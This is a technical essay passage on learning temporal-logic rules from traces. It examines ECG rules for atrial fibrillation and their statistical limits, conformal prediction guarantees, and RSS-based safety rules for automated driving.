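*On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, 2026) extends exact learning to rules with time limits. Suppose a job takes 3.5 seconds in a normal trace and 12.5 seconds in an anomalous one, with the same events in the same order. LTL cannot distinguish the traces. The paper's method looks for a whole number between the two delays, such as 12, and adds "the job finishes within 12 seconds" to both traces as a new true-or-false signal. Once it has added enough of these signals, an ordinary LTL learner can find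 a rule that separates the normal traces from the anomalous ones.

If any rule in their language separates the recorded traces, the method finds one. But the time for adding the signals can grow at least sixteenfold when the number of traces doubles, and the LTL learner then takes additional time. In a test with a simulated railway gate, that learner failed with 300 or more traces of each class. When redundant signals were removed first, it worked with up to 600 but failed at 750.

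The formulas in the gate experiment contained about 37 operators on average, or about 64 after redundant signals were removed. The best one classified 94.5% of 10,000 new traces correctly. More data did not always help. In the experiment with the longest traces, accuracy fell from 84.7% with 25 training traces per class to 80.9% with 100. The method also needs true-or-false signals as input. For heart rate, someone would first have to choose the bounds that turn each reading into "high" or "not high", and FERNN got stuck searching for those bounds.

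## Heart-rhythm rules and their error on new patients

FERNN's longer rules for heart recordings failed, but a rule with a single bound separated normal rhythm from atrial fibrillation with an error of about 10%. The enumerative method's rule had an error of about 7%. Both rules are short enough for a cardiologist to compare with what is known about the heart. It is harder to tell whether they would work as well on new patients.

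### Normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation

In sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, each beat starts with an electrical impulse from the sinoatrial node, in the right upper chamber. The impulse makes the two upper chambers, the atria, contract. The atrioventricular node then delays the impulse so that the atria can empty before the two lower chambers, the ventricles, pump the blood out. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It shows a small P wave when the atria contract, a sharp spike when the ventricles contract, and a T wave when the ventricles recover (Bartocci, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2013, *Learning Temporal Logical Properties Discriminating ECG models of Cardiac Arrhytmias*). The time between consecutive spikes is the beat interval.

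In atrial fibrillation, disorganised impulses constantly travel through the atria. The atria quiver instead of contracting together, so the ECG has no distinct P waves. The atrioventricular node passes on only some of the impulses, at unpredictable moments, so the intervals between beats vary without a pattern. Cardiologists diagnose fibrillation from these two ECG signs.

A high heart rate is not one of the signs. Fibrillation often makes the heart beat fast, but a patient taking drugs that slow the atrioventricular node may have fibrillation at 70 beats per minute, and a healthy person who is running can pass 150 in normal sinus rhythm.

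### Rules about the change in heart rate

Fronda and Abbas used 131 ten-second fragments of sinus rhythm and 133 of atrial fibrillation. They gave the learners two signals, the heart rate (hr) and its change from the previous time step (hr_diff). Neither signal contains the P wave, so the learners could use only one of the two diagnostic signs.

| Learner | Rule for normal rhythm | Meaning in practice | Error |
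|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerative | G(hr_diff < 5.80) | the rate never rises by 5.80 or more | 0.069 |
| FERNN, length 2 | G ¬(hr_diff ≤ −3.78) | the rate never falls by 3.78 or more | 0.10 |
| FERNN, graded labels | ¬((F hr ≥ 19.7) U (hr_diff ≤ −4.8)) | the rate never falls by 4.8 or more | 0.103 |
| Lattice | G[1, 5)(hr > 120.21) → G[6, 10)(hr < 86.68) | a rate that stays above 120 must then stay below 87 | much higher, shown only in a chart |

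The first half of the third rule is nearly always true, because any living patient's heart rate reaches 19.7 again later, except perhaps at the end of a recording. So in effect the rule only limits falls, as the second rule does. Fronda and Abbas, however, describe it as very different from the enumerative rule that supplied its labels.

The first three rules bound the change in only one direction, which is enough on these recordings. When beat intervals are irregular, a heart rate that jumps up soon drops again, so a ten-second fragment of fibrillation usually contains both large rises and large falls. An upper bound and a lower bound therefore perform about equally well.

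The lattice rule did badly because it tests the heart rate itself. It accepts every patient whose rate drops to 120 or below at any point between the first and fifth seconds, which includes most people at rest, with or without fibrillation. It rejects someone in sinus rhythm at a steady 130, because it requires a racing heart to slow to below 87 almost at once, which no ordinary heart does. Fronda and Abbas remark that an upper bound on a normal heart rate is useful but doesn't establish that the heart is free of fibrillation.

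### Conditions that would fool the rules

A fixed bound in beats per minute is stricter for a fast heart than for a slow one. Heart rate is 60 divided by the beat interval in seconds, so the same change in the interval moves a fast rate further. Fronda and Abbas do not explain how they computed the rate from the ECG. If hr_diff compares one beat with the next, the bound of 5.80 works out as follows:

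| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Beat interval (s) | Shortening that breaks the rule (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.20 | 0.125 |
| 75 | 0.80 | 0.057 |
| 120 | 0.50 | 0.023 |

At 120 beats per minute, a healthy person sets off the alarm if the next beat comes 0.03 seconds early. But at 50 beats per minute, a patient with fibrillation does not set it off as long as no interval is more than 0.12 seconds shorter than the one before. A rule that bounded each interval as a percentage of the previous one would avoid this problem and be just as easy to read.

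In many young, healthy people, the heart rate also rises with each breath in and falls with each breath out. This change is sometimes larger than these bounds allow, and both rules would then flag the person all day.

Early beats are a more common problem. Bartocci and colleagues note that a ventricle can occasionally start its own beat without medical significance, and doctors still call the overall rhythm normal. In one of their examples of normal rhythm, a beat of 0.53 seconds immediately precedes one of 1.31 seconds, so the rate falls from 113 to 46 beats per minute. Every rate-change rule in the table would flag this patient.

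The training data probably included few such cases. Fronda and Abbas credit their recordings to Paweł Pławiak, who published a collection of 1,000 fragments in 17 classes. *Classification and Self-Supervised Regression of Arrhythmic ECG Signals Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grabowski, Głomb and colleagues, 2022) lists the classes in a set with the same make-up. Early atrial beats (66 fragments) and early ventricular beats (133 fragments) are classed separately from sinus rhythm. An experiment that uses only the sinus and fibrillation classes therefore leaves out the most obvious source of false alarms, although a monitor on a hospital ward would have to handle patients with early beats too.

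Fibrillation can also look regular. If the atrioventricular node is blocked and a pacemaker drives the ventricles, they beat evenly while the atria are still fibrillating. *A Narrowband IoT Personal Sensor for Long-Term Heart Rate Monitoring* describes a test of a fibrillation detector on recordings of about ten hours each. The developers discarded one of the database's 23 patients, patient 07859, because that patient's fibrillation had an unusually constant rhythm. A rule on rate change would probably miss much of this patient's fibrillation, and a test on the other 22 patients could not reveal that error.

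Atrial flutter is a related rhythm in which one impulse circles the atria rapidly and regularly. If the atrioventricular node passes on every second impulse, the pulse is fast but even, and the rules classify it as normal. *Demonstration of the potential of white-box machine learning approaches to gain insights* groups flutter with fibrillation because they affect the ECG similarly, and notes that many patients with flutter later develop fibrillation. Missing flutter counts as an error only if the hospital wants the monitor to find it.

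### Earlier rules from heart recordings

Bartocci and colleagues started from recordings in which every beat already had a duration and a type, such as N for normal or V for an early ventricular beat, so they did not have to extract a rate from the raw signal. They wanted rules that separate three dangerous rhythms from normal rhythm. In bigeminy, early and normal beats alternate. In trigeminy, one early beat and two normal beats repeat. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast run of beats that start in a ventricle.

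The program first fits a statistical model to each rhythm in one patient's recordings. The model moves at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the type and duration of the beats it produces. The program then simulates the models and searches for a rule that the abnormal model satisfies often and the normal model seldom. It scores each rule by the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities of satisfying it. For trigeminy, the best rule required the pattern of one early beat and two normal beats to repeat for about 4.25 seconds. The trigeminy model satisfied this rule with probability 0.9968 and the normal model with probability 0.004.

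This work is unusual in that it also tested the rules on other patients, three for each rhythm. The rules still recognised the abnormal rhythms with an average probability of 0.99. The rules for bigeminy and trigeminy accepted normal rhythm more often than before, while the rule for ventricular tachycardia accepted it less often:

| Rhythm | Normal rhythm accepted, original patient | Normal rhythm accepted, three other patients |
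|---|---|---|
| Bigeminy | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| Trigeminy | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

These rules describe the disease, so accepting a normal rhythm is a false alarm. For trigeminy, the false-alarm probability was 20 times higher on the new patients.

On a larger set of real recordings, the false-alarm rate rose to 0.287, or about 23 of the roughly 80 normal recordings. Bartocci and colleagues traced nearly all of these false alarms to patients with slow hearts. A single early beat with two normal beats on each side is common in normal rhythm, and in a slow heart those five beats can last 4.25 seconds. The rule's time bound suited the patient who supplied the training data but not people whose hearts beat more slowly. Raising it to 7 seconds cut the false-alarm rate to 0.014 and still caught 0.906 of the trigeminy recordings. But Bartocci and colleagues chose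 the new bound after seeing these recordings, so the improved figures need to be tested on new ones. Because the rule was readable, they could find the cause of the false alarms and correct a single number.

In *Learning Specifications for Labelled Patterns*, Basset, Dang and colleagues used the shape of the heartbeat instead. An engineer writes a rule for a normal spike, with three blanks for the program to fill in. The signal must reach a minimum height near the moment in question and stay fairly flat just before and just after. Because the labels mark individual beats instead of whole traces, the program has to count mistakes in continuous time. It does this by finding the largest number of wrong moments that are all at least a set time apart. A mistake that lasts a few milliseconds then counts once, and two mistakes a minute apart count as two.

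The program maps which combinations of false positives and missed beats are achievable, and the user picks one. On one recording, the rule could find all the normal beats with one false positive. On another, it missed one beat and had no false positives. On a third, recording 100, finding every normal beat produced 33 false positives. Some beats in that recording have a normal shape but come too early or too late, and a rule about shape alone can't detect that. The rate-change rules respond to timing but ignore shape. A rule for fibrillation that used both diagnostic signs would need conditions on both shape and timing.

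Basset and colleagues fitted the blanks to each recording separately, so these results don't measure performance on a new patient. In a second experiment, they learned rules for identifying which of two days an ECG came from. One rule, learned from 23 traces, misclassified two of 861 test traces. This test set was nearly 15 times the size that the heart results of Fronda and Abbas imply, but all the traces came from the same person, so this result doesn't measure performance on a new patient either.

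### How much the test set can establish

The heart-data errors that Fronda and Abbas report to three decimals are consistent with a test set of 58 traces, and no smaller set fits them all. This size is an inference, and it differs slightly from the stated 80-20 split, which would put about 53 of the 264 fragments in the test set. The test set was clearly small in either case.

With so few traces, chance has a large effect. If each trace is an independent test, the 95% confidence intervals are:

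| Mistakes in 58 | Observed error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4% | 1% to 12% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 3% to 16% |
| 6 | 10.3% | 5% to 21% |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the rules could easily change on another test set. A rule that made six mistakes might have a true error rate of 5% or 20%.

The combined rate also does not distinguish missed fibrillation from false alarms. The enumerative method normally sets its bound so that no normal training trace raises an alarm. A rule that gave every trace the same verdict misclassified 27 traces, so the test set must have had 27 traces of one class and 31 of the other. If the enumerative method's four test mistakes were all missed fibrillation, its rule missed about one case in seven. Even with no false alarms on roughly 30 normal traces, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%.

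### Six patients with fibrillation

The number of patients matters more than the number of fragments. Plawiak (2017) states in *ECG signals (1000 fragments)* that the fragments came from 45 patients in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a public collection of half-hour recordings. Grabowski and colleagues report that the 283 fragments of sinus rhythm came from 23 people and the 135 fragments of fibrillation came from six.

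Fronda and Abbas used 133 fragments of fibrillation. If these came from this collection, they were nearly all of its fibrillation fragments, and at most six people supplied them. They may instead have come from a smaller collection from the same database. According to Pławiak, in *ECG signals (744 fragments)*, the smaller collection covers only 29 patients across all 17 classes, so it is unlikely to offer much more variety.

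Fronda and Abbas split the fragments 80-20 into training and test sets and do not mention keeping each patient's fragments together. The 133 fragments come from six patients, about 22 each. If a random split puts each fragment in the test set with a probability of 0.2, a patient with 22 fragments has a 99% chance of appearing in both sets. The test therefore measured how well the rules classify new fragments from patients already in the training set. A bound of 5.80 might suit these six patients and be wrong for a seventh, just as 4.25 seconds was wrong for slow hearts.

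The confidence intervals above are too narrow for the same reason. Suppose the test set has five fragments from each patient with fibrillation, and the mistakes on any two fragments from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. Each patient's five fragments then carry as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent ones, and 30 fragments carry as much as about ten.

Counting patients directly also gives an upper limit on the rule's error. Even if the rule had worked perfectly on six patients who were not in its training data, it could still fail on as many as 39% of all patients with fibrillation. At that failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures among six patients is 0.61⁶, or about 5%. To lower the limit from 39% to 5%, the rule would have to work on 59 new patients in a row.

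Random splits are still common. *ECG-LDC* (2026), which describes a compact single-heartbeat classifier, reports a random 70-30 split of the *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*, which has about 110,000 labelled beats from 47 people. Even a split by recording would not fully separate the patients, because recordings 201 and 202 come from the same person, according to the database's PhysioNet page.

Neural networks have the same problem, so comparing the rules with one shows only how much accuracy a single bound loses on familiar patients, not how well the rules would do in a clinic. Grabowski and colleagues trained networks to sort ten-second fragments into all 17 classes and repeated the test with 24 random splits. Across the splits, their basic network labelled 8 of 432 fibrillation fragments as sinus rhythm and none of 864 sinus fragments as fibrillation, which is far better than a rule with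 a 7% error.

The network does less well, however, as a plain alarm for anything other than normal rhythm. It put 90 of the 864 sinus fragments, about 10%, into some abnormal class, mostly early beats. With equal numbers of sinus and fibrillation fragments, its error would be about 6%, close to that of the rule G(hr_diff < 5.80). A second version of the network, which Grabowski and colleagues first trained to fill in missing pieces of ECG, would have an error of about 2.4%. The network also had a harder task than the rule because it had to separate 15 more classes. But its output doesn't show a nurse which change in heart rate set off the alarm.

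### When few people have the disease

The experiment's data contained about as much fibrillation as normal rhythm, but fibrillation is much rarer in most places where a monitor might be used. PhysioNet cautions against treating the database as a sample of the population, since its makers chose 25 of the recordings to include uncommon arrhythmias.

Suppose a rule is wrong on 10% of people with fibrillation and 10% of people without it, and 1% of the people it checks have fibrillation. Among 10,000 people, 100 have it, and the rule flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the other 9,900, so 90 of the 1,080 alarms are true, or about 8%. If the error rate in both groups is 5%, the share of true alarms rises to 16%, and if it is 20%, the share falls to 4%. The confidence interval for six mistakes in 58 includes error rates from 5% to 20%.

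For half the alarms to be true, the rule could flag at most 90 of the 9,900 people without fibrillation, a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test the rule on about 330 people without fibrillation and see no false alarms.

A rule that monitors a patient continuously checks 8,640 ten-second fragments a day. If it flags 10% of the fragments from a patient in sinus rhythm, it raises 864 false alarms a day. On a ward with twenty such patients, an alarm would sound about every five seconds. Nurses who hear that many false alarms turn the volume down, respond late or switch the monitor off, a problem that hospitals call alarm fatigue. They may then miss a real emergency even if the rule detects it.

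The monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged fragments in a row. The same heart produces all the fragments, so the errors are not independent. If they were, requiring three in a row would cut the false alarms from 864 to about 9 a day. A patient whose heart rate swings with every breath would break the rule in nearly every fragment, so waiting would only delay each false alarm by 20 seconds. Waiting would work better for a patient with an occasional early beat, but it would also make the monitor miss short episodes of fibrillation.

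### Adding a guarantee with conformal prediction

The confidence intervals describe how often a rule is wrong overall, but a nurse would also want to know which individual verdicts are doubtful. To show this, conformal prediction replaces each verdict with a set of possible labels. For a heart trace, the set can be "normal", "fibrillation", both, or neither. The user picks a tolerated error α, such as 0.1, and the method guarantees that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

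Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, adapt the method to learned STL rules. They set aside some labelled traces, the calibration set, which the learner doesn't see during training. After training, the procedure is:

1. Use part of the calibration set to find a margin m, the smallest distance from zero among the robustness values of correctly classified traces.
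2. Give each remaining calibration trace a score for its true label. The score is 0 if the trace is on the right side of the rule by at least m, 1 if its robustness is between −m and m, and a large number M if it is on the wrong side by more than m.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new trace, compute a score for each possible label, and put every label whose score doesn't exceed the threshold in the set.

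For example, if 85 of 99 calibration traces score 0, eight score 1 and six score M, the threshold for α = 0.1 is the 90th-lowest score, which is 1. A new trace then gets a single label if its robustness is above m or below −m. Otherwise it gets both labels, which tells the nurse that the rule is inconclusive. For α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score, which is M, and every trace gets both labels. This keeps the 95% guarantee but makes the monitor useless, because the rule is wrong too often to give single labels at that level.

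Li and colleagues' printed formula for m takes the minimum over all traces and counts a misclassified trace as zero, so a single mistake would make m zero and remove the doubtful zone. Their description avoids this because it includes only correctly classified traces.

The scores depend only on the order of the robustness values relative to m, so, unlike the tightness functions from earlier sections, they do not change with the units.

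The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration traces and the new trace were equally likely to come in any order. Then, apart from ties, the new trace's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. This holds for any rule, however bad, and requires no other assumption about how the signals behave.

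Li and colleagues also build a smooth version of the procedure into training. In each batch of training traces, half serve as the calibration set, and the program adjusts the rule so that the true label agrees well with those traces and the false label agrees badly. They used the same kind of network as TLINet and tested the system on two simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 2,000 movements, of which 400 were for calibration and 400 for testing. When the arm had to put a block in a basket without touching a barrier, training this way cut the error from 0.0125 to 0.005 (from five mistakes to two). When it had to place two blocks in order, the error fell from 0.0538 to 0.0218. The prediction sets still averaged one label with α as low as 0.005 for the first task and 0.01 for the second.

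The rule for the second task requires the first block to stay inside a box on the table from step 24 to step 38 and places no condition on the second block. Li and colleagues regard this simplification as sufficient, and on their data it nearly is. But a run in which the arm placed the first block correctly and dropped the second would satisfy the rule. The guarantee covers how often the set contains the true label on data like the calibration data, not whether the rule describes the task.

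### Guarantees for each class

A guarantee over all traces together is weak when one class is rare. If 1% of people have fibrillation, a program that always answers "normal" is right 99% of the time, so it would meet a 90% guarantee without detecting any cases.

Wang and colleagues calibrate each class separately. The threshold for "fibrillation" would come only from traces with fibrillation, and the guarantee would hold within that class. Their score measures how far a trace's robustness values disagree with the pattern of satisfied and broken rules that the class requires. With a target of 90%, they compared one shared threshold with separate ones:

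| Data | Classes | Coverage of the worst class, shared threshold | Coverage with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ships | 3 | 0.794 | about 0.92 |
| Synthetic paths | 7 | 0.460 | 0.872 |
| Robot arm | 12 | 0.750 | 0.870 |

Coverage is the share of traces whose set contains the true label. With the shared threshold, the sets for one class of synthetic paths left out the true label more than half the time, while the other six classes met the target. The last two figures in the right-hand column are still below 0.90. The guarantee allows this because it is an average over all possible calibration sets, and a class with few calibration traces can easily fall short. The robot data had 456 calibration traces for twelve classes, about 38 each. The improvement also made the sets for the robot data larger, from an average of 1.13 labels to 1.25.

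Separate thresholds also let a developer calibrate a heart monitor on equal numbers of normal and fibrillation traces and then use it where only 1% of people have fibrillation, because the guarantee within each class doesn't depend on how common that class is. False alarms are still a problem, though. A 90% guarantee for the normal class allows the monitor to leave out the label "normal" for 10% of people without fibrillation. If it labels all of that 10% "fibrillation" and catches 90% of the real cases, 8% of the alarms are true, as before.

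### Why a new patient can break the guarantee

Both versions assume that new traces are exchangeable with the calibration traces, at least within a class. This assumption fails when the calibration traces are ten-second fragments from six known patients and the new fragments come from a seventh. The six patients' fragments resemble each other in heart rate, medication and electrode position, and the seventh patient's may differ in all of these.

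An average guarantee can hide this. Suppose the calibration fragments come equally from six patients with fibrillation, and the prediction sets contain the true label for every fragment from five of them but only 40% of the fragments from the sixth. The overall coverage is (5 × 100% + 40%) / 6 = 90%, which meets the guarantee. For a new patient who resembles the sixth, the monitor would be wrong most of the time. It may also give no sign of the error, since patient 07859's steady fibrillation would look like a confident "normal".

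The guarantee can hold for new patients if patients are exchangeable and the developer calibrates on patients instead of fragments, for example by using one fragment from each. With n patients, the position in step 3 is at most n only if α is at least 1/(n + 1). Calibrating on all six patients with fibrillation therefore supports a guarantee of at most 6/7, or 86%, and leaves none for learning the rule. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 patients with fibrillation, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

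Another option is to calibrate on the patient who will wear the monitor, much as some insulin-pump monitors set thresholds for each patient. A cardiologist would first have to label some of that patient's recordings, and a patient who has never had an episode can't supply examples of fibrillation.

Wang and colleagues took a similar precaution with their robot data, grouping movements that shared video frames before dividing the data so that no frame appeared in two parts. Grouping ECGs by patient would likewise keep each patient in one part. *Demonstration of the potential of white-box machine learning approaches to gain insights* used a collection from Chapman University and Shaoxing People's Hospital with one ten-second ECG from each of 10,646 patients, so any random split keeps patients apart. A developer could test the bound of 5.80 on this collection without further training, count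 false alarms and missed fibrillation separately, and see how many of the false alarms came from early beats.

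## Rules for road vehicles

In the road-vehicle experiment by Fronda and Abbas, the anomalous traces were ordinary trips with the coordinates moved, and were unrelated to dangerous driving. A change in heart rate, by contrast, is at least related to atrial fibrillation.

The ordinary trips come from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft. Each trace gives a vehicle's position relative to where it started, x and y, and the change in each coordinate between time steps, x_diff and y_diff. To make an anomalous trace, Fronda and Abbas picked a real one at random, added a single number between −20 and 20 to all its x values, and did the same for y. All three learners performed worse on this task than on the other three.

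| Learner | Rule for real trips | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerative | F(y < 1.5) | 0.296 |
| FERNN, length 2 | F(y ≥ −1.4) | 0.302 |
| FERNN, free choice of length | F(x_diff ≤ 150.0) | 0.50 |
| Lattice | G[1, 25)(x > 50) → F[26, 50)(x < −10.34) | 0.50 |

FERNN's networks for lengths 3 to 6 also had an error of 0.50. A rule that accepts every trace would have the same error if half the traces were copies.

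### Why the rules failed

The lattice rule restricts only vehicles whose x value stays above 50 from almost the start of the recording. Hardly any vehicle can exceed 50 that early, even with 20 added to its x value, so the rule accepts nearly every trace.

The rule about x_diff could not have worked with any bound. If s is the shift, the change between two steps of a copy is

(x[t+1] + s) − (x[t] + s) = x[t+1] − x[t]

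which is the same as in the original trip. Two of the four signals therefore carry no information about which traces are copies.

The two rules about y do use the shift, but each detects it in only one direction. A real trip starts at about y = 0, so it satisfies F(y ≥ −1.4) at once. A copy breaks the rule only if the shift puts its starting y below −1.4 and y never rises back to that level. If vehicles hardly moved in the y direction, 18.6/40, or 46.5%, of the copies would break the rule, for an error of about 27%. The actual error of 30% fits this, since y does rise back in some copies.

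One of Fronda and Abbas's own results is evidence that the features are enough to separate the classes, though they suspect otherwise. When they left the weights in the choice blocks unrounded, the length-5 network had an error of only 0.07. The unrounded networks of lengths 3, 4 and 6 stayed at 0.50, but one success is enough to show that the features contain the necessary information.

Together, the two short rules come close to that result. A copy that never reaches −1.4 is always below 1.5, so no copy breaks both rules. If neither rule flags real trips, each flags about 40% of the copies. Joined with "and", they would flag about 80%, which gives an error of about 10%. The joined rule has length 5. The enumerative method timed out before reaching that length, and FERNN's rounded length-5 network probably stalled, as its heart networks did.

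The starting point should separate the classes even better, though this is inferred from the description of the data and Fronda and Abbas did not test it. If positions are relative to the start, every real trace begins at or near (0, 0), while each copy begins at the point it was shifted to. A comparison with no temporal operator applies only to the first sample, so (y > −2) ∧ (y < 2) would accept nearly all real traces and about 10% of the copies, for an error of 5%. With the same bounds on x, the rule would accept about 1% of the copies, provided the two shifts are independent. The bounds of 2 allow for a first sample taken a moment after the start.

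### Shifted trips and dangerous trips

Even a perfect rule for this task would be no use as a safety monitor. A copy brakes, turns and accelerates exactly as the original did, so the rule would detect only an offset in the coordinates. A real car three metres to the left of its proper path could be in the oncoming lane, but no rule about these traces can express that because they contain no lanes, kerbs or other vehicles.

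A developer can get more meaningful labels by defining the harm first. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, feed random input signals to a simulation model and label an input bad if the model's output breaks a stated requirement. Their program learns an STL rule for the good inputs. A second program then searches for an input that satisfies the rule but still leads to a bad output. If it finds one, that input is added to the bad inputs and the first program resumes learning.

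In one test, the model's output swung too widely if the second input fell below zero within three seconds of the first doing so. The learned rule was G[0, 20](u₁ < 0 → G[0, 5](u₂ ≥ 0)). It classified every test trace correctly, although it requires u₂ to stay at or above zero for five seconds when three would be enough. An engineer who knows the model can see this difference by reading the rule. For a car, the requirement could be a minimum gap to the vehicle in front, and a bad trace would be one that led to a near miss.

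Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) learn short STL rules of this kind for driving. The rules use signals a vehicle can observe to predict violations of a safety property it cannot observe directly. The paper reports better accuracy and explainability than existing methods in two autonomous-driving case studies. The training data come from a simulator, so the labels concern the hazard, but they are only as realistic as the simulated traffic.

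### A following distance from physics

Engineers can also derive a rule without traces. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, did this for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model they present in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematics. It starts from five plain rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

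Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes at up to B. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, may accelerate at up to A in the meantime, and then brakes at b or harder until it stops. A gap is safe if the cars do not collide even then. With speeds v_r for the rear car and v_f for the front car, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½A·ρ² + (v_r + A·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Take two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, A = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s²:

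- Before it brakes, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s.
- It then needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m.

The safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, or about 2.8 seconds of travel.

When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must accelerate at no more than A during the response time, then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the one in front, as long as that car does not brake harder than B or reverse. Unlike a learned bound such as −1.4, the safe-gap formula has a derivation that people can check line by line. An engineer at a car-parts firm found a small error in an early version of the formula and pointed it out on LinkedIn, and Braun (2018) wrote out the correction in *Minimum safe distance*.

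### The following distance in STL

Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, write the required response as an STL formula. Let S mean that the gap is larger than d, and let a_r and a_f be the accelerations of the rear and front cars. The symbol ○ means "at the next sample", and "p R q" ("release") means that q must hold until p becomes true. The rule is

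G((S ∧ ○¬S) → ○P)

where P is

S R[0, ρ)(a_r ≤ A ∧ a_f ≥ −B) ∧ S R[ρ, ∞)(a_r ≤ −b ∧ a_f ≥ −B)

Whenever a safe gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond properly until the gap is safe again, and the front car must not brake harder than the limit B. An unsafe gap alone does not break the rule, so a monitor that reports only violations will often raise its alarm after the response time has run out. A monitor that warns when the gap becomes unsafe gives the driver that time to react.

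In a recording of real motorway traffic, one car moved into another's lane about 20 m ahead of it. The formula's robustness was −7.00, which the monitoring program traced to the braking condition at 6.4 s. With b = 4, this means the rear car was accelerating at 3 m/s² when it should have been braking at 4 m/s² or more. An investigator would learn from this which car broke which condition and when.

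Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked 29 real motorway scenarios, and each check took about 21 milliseconds. They found violations in 5.9% of what they call monitored trajectories, or 12.3% when they included vehicles that were already too close at the start. They conclude that violations are not frequent.

The figures look worse for an alarm, which would sound so often that a driver would turn it off within minutes. An average scenario had 48 cars with 8.8 neighbours each, or about 12,250 pairs across the 29 scenarios, which matches the percentages if each check covered one pair. In that case, the 1,502 violations come to about one per car, in recordings that averaged 6.8 seconds.

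Some of these violations may be measurement noise. Sideways acceleration above the limit of 3 m/s² accounted for 62% of the violations that began from a safe position. If the accelerations were calculated from positions sampled every 0.1 s, an error of one centimetre in a single position would look like an acceleration of 2 m/s².

### Who chooses the numbers

Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose parameters that seemed reasonable for average passenger cars, because the recordings did not include vehicle types or road conditions. They then varied the values in one busy scenario, changing the sideways limits along with the others, and counted violations:

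| Parameters (m/s²) | ρ = 0.3 s | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2.75, b = 6, B = 5 | 20 | 33 | 435 |
| A = 5.5, b = 4, B = 10 | 90 | 204 | 606 |
| A = 8.25, b = 2, B = 15 | 261 | 583 | 902 |

The same traffic produces 20 or 902 violations, depending on the parameter values. For two cars at 20 m/s, the formula gives a safe gap of 2.3 m with the values at the top left, 55 m with those in the centre, and 376 m with those at the bottom right. The top row also breaks the proof's assumption that b is smaller than B. Calculating the cars' movements directly for the top-left case gives a safe gap of about 3 m, so the formula's 2.3 m would allow a collision.

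Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulators should set the parameters, with different values for human drivers and automated cars, and for wet or icy roads. They describe the choice as a trade-off, because a very high B covers nearly every way the front car could brake but amounts to assuming that car is standing still. In the worked case, the safe gap would grow from 56.5 to 81.5 m, and traffic could not flow normally.

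*Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) argues that the pessimism itself is a problem because worst-case scenarios are not always meaningful. It applies the requirements only to the car under test, not to the vehicles around it. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Mansion and colleagues (2024) accept the RSS distance and use it to define danger in the scenarios of an international standard for automated driving, which leaves them fewer parameters to tune.

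Traffic law is another source of rules, and researchers have translated much of motorway law into temporal logic. The law sets some of the numbers, such as speed limits. The main difficulty is the exceptions, which the formula must include to avoid flagging lawful driving.

Even a sound rule may not prevent a collision if the vehicle's software overrides it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a test in which animals crossed the road. The RSS monitor requested braking, but the car's software kept its original plan because that plan had a higher score, and later braking did not prevent the collisions. In another test, with a pedestrian in the lane, the same monitor did prevent a collision.

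### Rules learned from ordinary traffic

In *Mining Road Traffic Rules with Signal Temporal Logic and Grammar-Based Genetic Programming*, Pigozzi, Medvet and Nenzi (2021) used genetic search to learn both the structure and the numerical parameters of STL rules from thousands of unlabeled real vehicle trajectories. They believe theirs was the first such study on real road traffic, and they suggest using the rules to monitor traffic and plan safety campaigns.

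Rules like these describe what drivers usually do, so using them as alarms would flag drivers for being unusual. If most drivers on a road follow at 25 m, a rule fitted to their behaviour will accept 25 m, although the RSS formula with the worked parameters requires more than twice that at 20 m/s. Because the mined rule reflects how people actually drive, it would help a planner find where they follow too closely.

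*Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) presents Quivr, a system that uses a person's examples to learn what to look for in traffic-camera video, such as one car turning in front of another. An engineer first draws the lanes on the image. Quivr then builds a query from blocks such as "car A is in lane 1" or "the two cars are closer than θ". The query for a turn is "A is in lane 1, then anything, then A is in lane 2". The query language resembles STL, but each block can describe a stretch of a trajectory instead of a single moment.

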